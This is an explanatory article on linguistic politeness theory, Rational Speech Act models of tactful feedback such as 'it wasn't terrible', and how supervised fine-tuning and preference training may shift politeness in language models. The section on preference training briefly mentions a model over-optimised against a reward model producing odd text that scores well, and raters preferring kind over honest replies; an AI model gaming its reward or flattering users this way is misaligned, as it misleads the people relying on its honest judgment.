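# How post-training changes politeness in language models: base and instruction-tuned versions compared

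## Polite speech and the training of chat models

In linguistics, politeness covers how speakers adjust their words to protect the feelings and standing of the people they talk to. It belongs to pragmatics, the study of how context and a speaker's intentions shape what an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, begin with the example of a friend who has written a bad poem and asks for an opinion. Rather than call it bad, a speaker might say that it "wasn't terrible", or praise the lines that worked and not mention the others.

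People now ask chat assistants questions like the friend's. The language model inside an assistant is trained in two phases. Pretraining, on a very large body of text, produces a base model, which can only continue text. Post-training then turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests in a way people like. This second phase could bring the model's answer about the poem closer to what a person would say, or take it further away. Post-training uses human judgments of answers, which pretraining does not, but what people like to hear about their poems may differ from what their friends actually tell them.

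### Face and the four kinds of strategy

Most work on the subject starts from face, a person's public self-image, as in "saving face" or "losing face". The sociologist Erving Goffman brought the term into the study of conversation. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) built a general theory on it from a close study of three unrelated languages, Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and English. In their account, everyone wants to be liked and approved of (positive face) and to act without interference (negative face). "Positive" and "negative" imply no praise or blame.

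Many ordinary acts threaten positive or negative face. Criticism and disagreement threaten the listener's positive face, while requests, reminders and advice threaten negative face because they press the listener to do something. Speakers can also threaten their own face, for instance by apologising. An honest verdict on the poem therefore threatens the friend's positive face, and a suggestion to rewrite the ending also threatens the friend's negative face.

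Brown and Levinson describe four ways to handle such an act, plus silence as a fifth. The bus-fare examples below come from the University of Southampton's *social interaction and face*, a teaching page in which someone at a bus stop finds their wallet empty. The parallel answers about the poem are invented.

| Strategy | Asking for the bus fare | Answering about the poem |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt statement | "Give me some money!" | "It's bad." |
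| Positive politeness | "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow." | "I love the storm in verse two. Let's get the ending up to that." |
| Negative politeness | "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could I possibly borrow some money" | "I'm no judge of poetry, but perhaps the ending could be a little shorter?" |
| Off-record hint | "Oh no, I'm out of cash" | "Endings are so hard, aren't they?" |
| Silence | Walk home | Change the subject |

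Speakers use positive politeness to show closeness, by claiming friendship, paying a compliment or showing interest. They use negative politeness to keep a distance, through apologies, hedges such as "perhaps", and indirect requests. A speaker who hints can deny the implied meaning, because the actor "cannot be held to a particular intent" (*Face Threatening Acts*, University of Southampton, 2009). The line between hints and open statements is not sharp. "Could I possibly borrow" is literally a question about ability, but it is so conventional that nobody mistakes it for one, and it counts as an open request. "Wasn't terrible" is harder to classify because the listener has to infer the criticism, as with a hint, but few listeners would miss it.

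The wrong kind of politeness can hurt a reply even when its content is right. Zhao and Hawkins contrast "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" with a reply that opens with "I love your creativity here". Where people expect warmth like that of the second reply, the hedges in the first can come across as cold or insincere.

What decides the choice, in Brown and Levinson's theory, is how heavy the threat is. Three quantities add up to its weight:

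$$W = D + P + R$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between speaker and listener, $P$ is the listener's power over the speaker, and $R$ is the size of the imposition as members of the culture rank it. As $W$ grows, speakers move down the table, from bluntness towards silence. The poet's sister can say "it's bad" with little risk of offence. If the poet is the speaker's manager, $P$ rises and a hedge or a hint becomes more likely. If the poet plans to read the piece at a wedding the next day, $R$ rises as well. Nobody measures these quantities in real units, so the formula is best read as a list of the factors that matter and the direction of their effects.

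### Politeness in other languages

Brown and Levinson meant the scheme to hold for every society, and other linguists have attacked this claim most. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, argued from Japanese that negative face assumes a self with a private territory to defend, while Japanese speakers care more about their position in a group. Her best-known example is "Today is Saturday", which can end in *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, depending on whom the speaker addresses. The speaker has to pick one even though the remark threatens nobody's face, which is hard to explain if polite forms exist to repair such threats.

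One reply is that the formula covers the case, since the forms grow more polite as the listener's power grows. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, finds this insufficient because it does not explain why a remark about the day of the week should count as a threat at all. Haugh instead proposes that polite Japanese acknowledges a person's place, meaning both the group someone belongs to and the rank that sets them apart, and he keeps face as a useful notion for English. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, defends more of the original theory, arguing that Japanese speakers soften threats with much the same devices as English speakers, and that cultures differ in what counts as a loss of face and in how openly speakers must attend to it.

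The argument matters less for the poem example than for the weekday example, because almost every account treats criticising a friend's work as a threat to face. How much to soften the criticism, and with which words, still varies between languages. Anyone who claims that a model is polite "like a person" therefore has to specify which people. With that caution, the four strategies remain the common vocabulary for describing politeness. Haugh and Kadar (2013), in *Understandings of Politeness*, grant Brown and Levinson's framework "an unprecedented status" inside and outside the field, despite the charge of cultural bias. Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes a later turn towards treating politeness as something speakers negotiate during an interaction. A test that scores single replies cannot capture this negotiation.

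### Pretraining: continuing text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the product of these steps:

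$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model with weights $\theta$, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that existing text becomes as probable as possible. Put as a loss to minimise, the next-token objective is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

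If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gave the token a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If three in ten remarks about bad poems in the training text say "it wasn't terrible", an ideal base model would give that wording a probability of 30 per cent in the same context.

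In a sense, pretraining already pushes a model towards human choices. But these are the choices of whoever wrote the training text, including novelists and forum posters, and what people write about poems in public may not resemble what they tell a friend.

A base model also continues the text it is given and may not answer the user. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to two models. Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and ends with a string of dated fragments like those found on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

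Given the prompt "My friend showed me a bad poem and asked what I think," a base model could continue in the first person, "I said it was lovely and have felt guilty ever since", or produce a page of replies from an advice forum. A tuned model would address the user and probably recommend praising one line before suggesting a change. The base model's story describes a character being polite, while the tuned model gives advice as an assistant, so a fair comparison needs a task in which both produce the same kind of text.

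### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect example requests, each with a good answer, and train the base model on them with the same next-token loss as before. According to Lambert, the model is now trained only on text in question-and-answer form, and afterwards a fixed sequence of tokens in the prompt is enough to make it reply like an assistant.

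The good answers can come from another model instead of from people. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that in this phase each Ministral 3 model, one of a family of small open-weight models from the French company Mistral, learned from the output of a larger model, Mistral Medium 3. A model trained this way learns politeness by imitating another assistant, and only indirectly from people.

SFT is also limited in how it teaches tone. It raises the probability of one answer to each request, token by token, without showing the model which other answers would have been worse. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation. One reply begins "You'll be fine" and tells the user to stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run. Both contain usable advice, and choosing between them requires judging each reply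 as a whole.

### Preference training

Preference training supplies such judgments. In the standard sequence, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the SFT model first writes several answers to each prompt and people compare them. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate network that gives an answer a numerical score $r(x, y)$, so that its scores predict the comparisons. The usual formula makes the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depend on the difference between their scores:

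$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that its answers score well. High scores cannot be the only aim, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a language model trained hard enough against it will find odd text that scores well. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model:

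$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers to the training prompts. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The best possible solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

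Suppose there are only two possible answers about the poem, one frank and one gentle, and the SFT model gives each half the time. Suppose also that 73 of 100 raters prefer the gentle answer, which corresponds to a score one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best solution gives the gentle answer 73 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the gentle answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time, even though 27 raters preferred the frank one. Actual training may not reach this optimum, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect. The next-token loss is lowest when the model reproduces the spread of human answers, whereas the penalty in the reward objective only keeps the model close to the spread of the reference model, not to the spread among people.

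Two methods dominate the studies of tuned models, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both have the same objective. In PPO, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights a limited distance towards the answers that scored well, over many rounds. DPO uses a stored collection of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. It adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. As *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training. PPO therefore corrects the model's current habits, while standard DPO learns only from contrasts already in its collection. This division is no longer strict. The Ministral 3 models were trained with an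 online form of DPO, in which the current model writes two answers and a reward model ranks them.

Many recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, associates SFT with form, preference tuning with taste, and this newer stage with judgment. No program can check whether a remark about a poem was tactful, so politeness is most likely to change during preference training, though the tone of the SFT data may also affect it.

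Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, in which post-training mostly amplifies behaviour that the base model already contains. If this applies to politeness, a tuned model would use roughly the same compliments, hedges and hints as the base model, but in different proportions. Lambert expects the view to hold mainly for lighter post-training, as developers spend more computation on this phase.

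### Three meanings of "human-like"

Whether post-training makes a model more human-like depends on which of three meanings of "human-like" is used. In the strict sense, the model's distribution of answers matches people's. Suppose a hundred people answer a friend who asks for their opinion, and forty say "it wasn't terrible", thirty "it was good", twenty "it was bad" and ten "it was amazing". A human-like model in this sense gives these answers in about the same proportions. A model that always replies "it wasn't terrible" gives the most common answer but matches poorly, because sixty of the hundred people said something else.

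Understanding polite speech is a different ability from producing it. For example, a model may read that a listener called a poem "not terrible" and have to work out what the listener thought of it. A model might do this perfectly and never use the phrase itself.

Raters who compare a friend's reply with a model's may also prefer the model's because it is kinder or better phrased, even if hardly any friend would write it. Zhao and Hawkins make the related point that such preferences do not show whether a model uses the same linguistic means as people do.

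The training objectives fit some of these meanings better than others. The next-token loss rewards a model for matching the choices in written text. Preference training rewards it for producing responses preferred by one group of raters, or by a model of those raters. Neither objective directly measures whether the model has understood what a speaker meant, so any gain or loss in that understanding is a side effect.

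## How people soften criticism

Zhao and Hawkins compare language models' answers with human answers from *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* by Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), which is also the source of the poem that "wasn't terrible". That study includes a mathematical model of the speaker, which *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits to language models' answers.

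### Ann's answer to Bob

Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people with U.S. internet addresses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Each participant read 12 short stories. In one, Bob has given a poem recital without knowing how good it was, and he asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, "How was my poem?" A row of zero to three hearts shows what Ann really thinks. The story also gives her goal, which is to be accurate and informative, to make Bob feel good, or to do both. Each participant saw every combination of the three goals and four ratings once.

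Participants then chose what Ann would most likely say. They picked "It was" or "It wasn't" from one menu and "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing" from another, giving eight possible phrases. The settings originated in *Talking with tact* (2016), for which Yoon, Tessler and colleagues wrote 13 contexts, including a talk, a cello solo and a cake.

The researchers preregistered the prediction that a speaker who wants to be both truthful and kind about poor work will use negation, as in "It wasn't terrible". As predicted, negation rose more steeply as the work got worse under the combined goal than under either the informative or the kind goal alone. The difference in regression slope was 1.33 against the informative goal (95 per cent interval 0.98 to 1.69) and 0.50 against the kind goal (0.07 to 0.92). The interval for the kind goal comes close to zero, so the evidence for that difference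 is much weaker.

*I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which used a five-heart scale. Participants expected direct praise for good work, worth four or five hearts, whatever the speaker's goal.

"Wasn't terrible" is useful to Ann because it commits her to so little. A formal re-implementation of *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* lists how many raters, in a separate task, judged that each adjective fitted each rating. All 49 raters accepted "terrible" for zero hearts, 26 for one heart, and none for two. "It wasn't terrible" is therefore strictly false of a zero-heart poem, but Bob can still take it to mean that the poem was rather poor, which he could hardly do with "It was good".

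### Speakers and listeners who reason about each other

The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of probabilistic models in which a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and the listener interprets them by inferring why the speaker chose them. In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) give the example of a speaker who uses one word to refer to a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. On hearing "blue", a listener who considers only literal meaning gives the two blue objects equal chances. A listener who also considers the speaker's choice of word reasons that a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", and gives the blue square a 60 per cent chance.

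In the feedback task, the objects are the four possible ratings. The *literal listener*, $L_0$, starts with equal beliefs about them and updates on the bare meaning of the phrase $w$:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid w) \propto \mathcal{L}(w, s)\, P(s)$$

Here $s$ is the true number of hearts, $P(s)$ is the listener's belief before hearing the phrase, and $\mathcal{L}(w,s)$ measures how well the phrase fits the rating, from 0 to 1. For "wasn't terrible", the textbook chapter *Social reasoning about social reasoning* gives fitted values of 0.27, 0.53, 0.73 and 0.92 for zero to three hearts. Dividing each by their sum gives beliefs of about 11, 22, 30 and 38 per cent.

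The *first-order speaker*, $S_1$, wants two things from this listener. Informational utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true rating, so it is highest when the listener ends up believing the truth. Social utility is the average rating the listener comes to believe in, since Bob would rather have written a three-heart poem than a one-heart poem. A single number $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture:

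$$U_{S_1}(w; s, \phi) = \phi \, \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid w) + (1-\phi)\, \mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(s' \mid w)}[V(s')] - C(w)$$

With $\phi = 1$ the speaker cares only about truth, and with $\phi = 0$ only about Bob's feelings. $V(s')$ is the value of a rating to Bob, which the model sets equal to the number of hearts, and $C(w)$ is a charge for longer phrases, so that negation has to earn its extra word. The speaker favours phrases of high utility without always choosing the best one:

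$$P_{S_1}(w \mid s, \phi) \propto \exp\left[\alpha \, U_{S_1}(w; s, \phi)\right]$$

A large $\alpha$ makes the choice nearly certain, and a small one makes it nearly random.

### A zero-heart poem and three phrases

An invented example shows the trade-off. The poem deserves zero hearts, and Ann can say only "bad", "wasn't terrible" or "good". We set $\alpha$ to 1 and apply no penalty for the extra word in "wasn't terrible". The table gives the literal listener's beliefs after each phrase and how often Ann uses it.

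| Phrase | Belief in 0, 1, 2, 3 hearts | Average hearts | Share at φ = 0.9 | Share at φ = 0.5 | Share at φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0 | 0.4 | 71% | 37% | 12% |
| "wasn't terrible" | 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.9 | 21% | 37% | 39% |
| "good" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 | 2.3 | 8% | 26% | 50% |

At $\phi = 0.5$, "bad" scores half of $\ln 0.7$ plus half of 0.4, or 0.02. "Wasn't terrible" scores half of $\ln 0.15$ plus half of 1.9, or almost exactly zero, and "good" scores −0.35. Raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total gives the shares in the table. "Wasn't terrible" scores almost as high as "bad" because it is much kinder, though less true.

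When $\phi$ lies between about 0.27 and 0.49, "wasn't terrible" is Ann's best option. This explanation of polite negation is fragile because it depends on the penalty for the extra word. If the penalty is 0.35, as in the textbook chapter's code, no value of $\phi$ makes the negated phrase best. Ann should then either tell the truth or flatter Bob, but the participants in the experiment expected her to do neither.

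### What Bob thinks of Ann

The missing piece, in Yoon and colleagues' account, is that Ann also cares how she comes across. To represent this, the model needs a listener who wonders about her motives. The *pragmatic listener*, $L_1$, hears a phrase and infers the rating and Ann's mixture $\phi$ at the same time:

$$P_{L_1}(s, \phi \mid w) \propto P_{S_1}(w \mid s, \phi)\, P(s)\, P(\phi)$$

Real listeners do something like this. In the 2016 study, 35 participants read a speaker's comment on something such as a cake and guessed the speaker's real opinion. When they knew the speaker was trying to be nice, they discounted praise, "amazing" more than "okay", but took criticism at face value. The model accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in average guesses about honest and nice speakers. Its predictions were poor for speakers who were trying to be mean, because participants heard "amazing"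 from them as sarcasm, which the model does not include.

Suppose, in the invented example, that Bob thinks Ann's $\phi$ is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. After "good", he gives the zero-heart rating a probability of 16 per cent, compared with the literal listener's 5, because he allows for flattery. He also infers what type of speaker Ann is. After "bad", he is 55 per cent sure that she is the mostly truthful type. After "good", the mostly kind type is most likely, at 42 per cent, and after "wasn't terrible", the balanced type is slightly ahead, at 35 per cent. That lead widens with $\alpha$ at 4.47, the value fitted to the human data. Bob then gives the balanced type 49 per cent after "wasn't terrible", compared with 25 after "bad" and 28 after "good".

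The *second-order speaker*, $S_2$, makes use of this. She chooses her words for the pragmatic listener and adds a third aim, presentational utility, which is high when the listener attributes to her the mixture $\phi$ she wants to project:

$$U_{S_2}(w) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid w) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_{L_1}(s' \mid w)}[V(s')] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid w) - C(w)$$

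The three weights $\omega$ add up to one, and the choice rule is the same exponential as before. For the first-order speaker, $\phi$ was her actual balance between truth and kindness. Here $\phi$ is the balance the speaker wants Bob to see, and the $\omega$ weights describe her actual goals.

### The weights that fit people

Nobody told participants that Ann cared about her image. Yoon and colleagues estimated all the weights from the choices people made under each goal:

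| Goal in the story | Informational weight | Social weight | Presentational weight | Projected φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

As one would expect, the social weight is nearly zero when Ann wants only to inform and largest when she wants only to be kind. More surprisingly, the presentational weight is the largest of the three under every goal. The informational weight is the same under the informative and combined goals, which differ mostly in the image Ann projects. That image is kinder under the combined goal (0.36, against 0.49 under the informative goal).

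With these numbers, the invented example gives results much like people's choices. If $\alpha$ is 4.47, the weights are those for the combined goal, and Ann wants to pass for the balanced type, she says "wasn't terrible" 52 per cent of the time, "bad" 40 per cent and "good" 8 per cent. Without the presentational goal, and with the weights of 0.54 and 0.46 that Yoon and colleagues estimated for a model with only truth and kindness, she says "wasn't terrible" 23 per cent of the time and "bad" 51 per cent.

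The comparison on the real data supports the same conclusion. The full model explained 97 per cent of the variance in the choices, but a model without the social aim explained 96 per cent and one without the presentational aim explained 92. The scores are all high because many phrases are almost never chosen in a given situation, which any sensible model predicts. The researchers therefore also compared how probable each model made the data, averaged over all its possible settings, which penalises a model for being flexible enough to fit anything. The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the runner-up. The full model was also the only one that predicted a strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work deserved zero hearts and the speaker wanted to be truthful and kind.

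There are two reasons for caution. First, the group arrived at the third aim after simpler versions had failed. In the 2017 study, a model with a single mixture explained 96 per cent of the variance but still produced too little negation under the combined goal. Registering the 2020 test in advance guards against fitting the model to that data set, but both studies used much the same task. Second, the formal re-implementation suggests that the headline result depends on fine details of what the words mean. When its code takes the raters' raw acceptance rates as the meanings of the words, "terrible" and "wasn't terrible" come out indistinguishable for a zero-heart poem under the combined goal. This doesn't refute the original analysis, which estimated the meanings together with everything else, and the re-implementation also rounds $\phi$ to a coarse grid.

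The weights are also hard to interpret on their own. Informational utility is a logarithm and social utility is a count of hearts, so a weight of 0.31 on one and 0.25 on the other does not mean the speaker cares more about kindness. The estimates also depend on which aims the model includes. When Yoon and colleagues removed the social aim, the projected $\phi$ for the kind goal fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Comparing a language model's weights with the human ones therefore requires fitting the same version of the equations to both.

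### What the experiment leaves out

Participants predicted what Ann would say and did not have to face Bob themselves. Someone who expects tact from Ann might still be blunter, or tell a bigger lie, when a friend is waiting for an answer. Participants also had only eight phrases to choose from. In conversation, as Yoon and colleagues point out, Ann could say that it is hard to write a good poem, or praise a metaphor she liked. Praising the metaphor would be positive politeness in Brown and Levinson's terms, which participants could express only with "good" and "amazing". The experiment can show when people prefer a vague phrase to a direct one, but not how often they would use negation if they could say anything.

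The model also defines kindness as making Bob believe now that the poem deserves a high rating. But if the poem is bad and Bob plans to read it at a wedding, it may be kinder to warn him. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a value function that accounts for later consequences, but they did not build one.

The stories don't specify how well Ann and Bob know each other, although distance and power are two of the three quantities in Brown and Levinson's formula. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) added both to a German version of the task in *Modeling Social Influences on Indirectness in a Rational Speech Act Approach*. They asked 84 native speakers, mostly students, to rate how directly someone would give an opinion on work worth one heart out of five, from 0 (very direct) to 100 (very indirect). The median was 34.5 for a close friend, 69.5 for an easy-going boss, 85 for a distant colleague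 and 98.5 for a dreaded boss. Distance seems to have mattered at least as much as power, since people expected more indirectness towards the colleague than towards the easy-going boss.

The relationship also affected how participants interpreted what the speaker said. When a speaker called a close friend's work *großartig* ("amazing"), participants put the speaker's real opinion at 4.8 hearts, compared with 3.7 when the speaker said it to a dreaded boss. Lumer and Buschmeier tried two ways of adding this to the first-order model, letting the relationship change either $\phi$ or how strongly the speaker values high ratings. The two did about equally well, so a shift towards politeness in the data is not enough by itself to identify which part of the speaker has changed.

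All the human weights in the table come from people in the United States answering in English, and other cultures may weigh the aims differently. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) tests this idea with a related model, in which speakers balance being informative, brief and kind. Cultures may differ in this balance and in what the words literally mean. Yoon and colleagues mention that a group in which everyone wants to look honest could become more and more critical. In their model, a speaker who wants to *look* informative is harsher than one who simply is informative, because listeners cannot attribute harsh words to kindness.

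### Other explanations of the same choice

Older accounts explain indirect speech by conflict between speaker and listener. Someone who hints at a bribe to a police officer can deny it if the officer turns out to be honest, and Steven Pinker and colleagues extend this idea of plausible deniability to everyday requests. Yoon and colleagues reply that people are also polite to friends, whose interests they share, and that their own model produces indirect speech from cooperative aims alone. They still expect deniability to matter when speaker and listener are in conflict. That distinction seems fair, since Ann has little to deny to Bob, who asked for her opinion. In Robert van Rooy's game-theoretic account, being polite puts the speaker at a social disadvantage, such as a loss of status or a debt to the listener. Yoon and colleagues suspect that this disadvantage could be derived from the social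 and presentational aims in their own model.

Carcassi and Franke (2023) describe politeness as strategic truth-stretching, in which a speaker talks as if the work were somewhat better than it is, without straying too far from the truth. If Ann treats a zero-heart performance as a one-heart performance, she can defensibly say "It wasn't terrible", since 23 of the 49 raters would not have called a one-heart performance terrible. This account does not require that Ann wants to look honest. To distinguish it from the presentational account, an experiment would have to vary what the listener can learn about the speaker. If Bob reads Ann's comment without knowing who wrote it, Ann has much less reason to protect her image but the same reason to stretch the truth.

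Convention may also explain some of these choices. "Not bad" and "wasn't terrible" are stock phrases, and a speaker could pick one because other people do, without reasoning about Bob's view of her. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* presents a model that combines what a phrase achieves for the speaker with what the community expects. Its experiment used an artificial language so that the researchers could separate how well a form worked from how often other speakers used it. Left to themselves, participants favoured the form that worked better, so habit alone does not explain their choices. In English the useful phrase is often also the common one, so the choices of Ann's 202 advisers cannot show whether they picked a phrase because it worked or because it was common.

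## How to compare a base model with its tuned version

A researcher can give Ann's eight phrases to a language model as well as to a person. To see how post-training changed the answers, the researcher needs two models that differ only in post-training. A matched pair, meaning a base model and the tuned model made from it, comes close. The two share an architecture, size and pretraining, so none of these can explain a difference in their answers.

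Comparisons between unmatched groups of base and tuned models are harder to interpret. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open-weight models which of two things, such as a banjo or a car, was more like a third. The tuned models grouped the concepts more like people do, but they may have differed from the base models in size, age and training text as well. A regression can adjust for size but not for unpublished training text. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, instead compared 120 base models with tuned counterparts from the same developer.

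Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows only the total effect of post-training, even if the pair is perfectly matched. For Alibaba's Qwen2, post-training means SFT followed by DPO, and many newer models also go through reinforcement learning. If SFT made a model blunter and preference training made it warmer, the comparison would not separate the two effects.

Open pipelines let researchers compare models at each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their training data and intermediate versions, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes, and does much the same for Tülu 3, its post-training recipe built on Meta's Llama 3.1. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used both families to test how well models explain a speaker's intentions after pretraining, SFT and DPO. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a language-model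 judge rated the base model's explanations better than the SFT model's 57 per cent of the time, and the DPO model's better than the base model's 86 per cent of the time. Comparing only the base and DPO models would have missed the decline after SFT.

The DPO model starts from the SFT model, so comparing the two shows what DPO adds to SFT but not what DPO would do alone. Some tuned models can't be compared with their base versions at all, because the base versions were never released. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the case for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, although the tuned model's weights are public.

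### Instructions in the pretraining data

Many developers now mix instructions into pretraining, so a base model has not necessarily seen only ordinary text. Alibaba did so from the start, according to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Yang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) that the aim was to make the base model better at learning from examples and following instructions. They also used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. For Qwen3, Alibaba extracted text from PDF-like documents and used Qwen2.5 to clean it up, which yielded trillions of tokens, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The cleaned-up documents may contain some of Qwen2.5's own wording, even though they are not instructions.

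The Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on the kind of material that is supposed to separate it from the tuned model. In the Olmo 3 recipe, "midtraining" follows the main pretraining run and uses 100 billion tokens. Of these, 1.1 billion come from Tülu 3's SFT data and 5 billion from Flan, an older collection of benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. Another 8 billion or so are step-by-step reasoning, much of it written by other models. By comparison, *OLMoTrace* (2025) counts 1.6 billion tokens in the entire post-training data of OLMo 2 32B, and about 4,600 billion in the data used before post-training.

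Ettinger and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat. In a trial that included them, the base model kept producing these tokens in its own output. Its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 49 per cent to zero, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several base models 500 maths questions with no surrounding text. Another model judged whether each output answered the question or continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without that description. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 maths models on questions joined to their answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo*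 (2025) likewise describes the Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions.

If a base model has already learned an assistant's manners, comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of post-training. Finding no difference in a Qwen pair is therefore weaker evidence than finding none in a pair whose base model saw little or no assistant text. Nobody has measured how large this problem is for politeness, but *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on how models report on themselves, offers some reassurance. OLMo 2's pretraining data contains assistant transcripts, whereas the data for Pythia, an older model family, dates from before they were common. The paper predicted that these transcripts would teach a small OLMo 2 base model the behaviour it was studying, but the measure of that behaviour stayed flat through four trillion tokens.

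### Getting a base model to answer

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model given only a question may repeat it, invent more questions or add background. The simplest remedy is to write a text whose natural continuation is the answer. Studdiford and colleagues added "Answer:" to the prompt for base models. For the poem, the story could stop after *Ann said, "It*. This works well with a fixed set of phrases. In free writing, the base model may continue with Bob's reply and the rest of the evening, so the researcher has to decide where Ann's answer ends.

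Another option is to put a few example questions and answers in the prompt. These show the model what to do, but they also set the tone of its answer. If the examples give blunt verdicts on poems, the model's own verdict will probably be blunt too.

Lin and colleagues deliberately used this in URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens with general instructions and three examples. The example answers open by engaging with the question, continue with a detailed list where one fits, and close with a short summary. GPT-4 rated how engaging the resulting answers were from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B scored 3.09 with a simple template, 3.23 with plain examples and 4.65 with URIAL, almost the same as its tuned version at 4.70. But on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that tuned models scored higher than base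 models with URIAL in most cases. The GPT-4 base model with URIAL scored 7.96 in the first turn and 5.04 in the second.

URIAL is a poor choice for measuring how polite a base model is, because its instructions, which Lin and colleagues adapted from those for Llama 2's chat model, include a request to be polite. One of its examples also shows a reply comforting a user whose friend has stolen money. If a base model praises Bob's metaphors when given this prompt, the prompt may be the reason.

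The same paper contains evidence that this matters. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2's 7B chat model answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base model would have ranked each token. The chosen token was the base model's top choice 78 per cent of the time and in its top three 92 per cent of the time. The rest were often words of style and courtesy, such as "Thank", "Great", "sorry" and "However". Though few, these tokens account for much of what makes a reply polite. The procedure also gives the base model everything the chat model has written so far. After "Thank you for asking!", the two continue alike, but a base model on its own might never have begun that way.

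The last option is to give the base model the tuned model's chat format, though it may never have seen that format's markers. The choice of template can greatly affect results. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, averaged 38 per cent on five maths tests with no template, 27 per cent with Qwen's chat template and zero with a template describing a user and an assistant.

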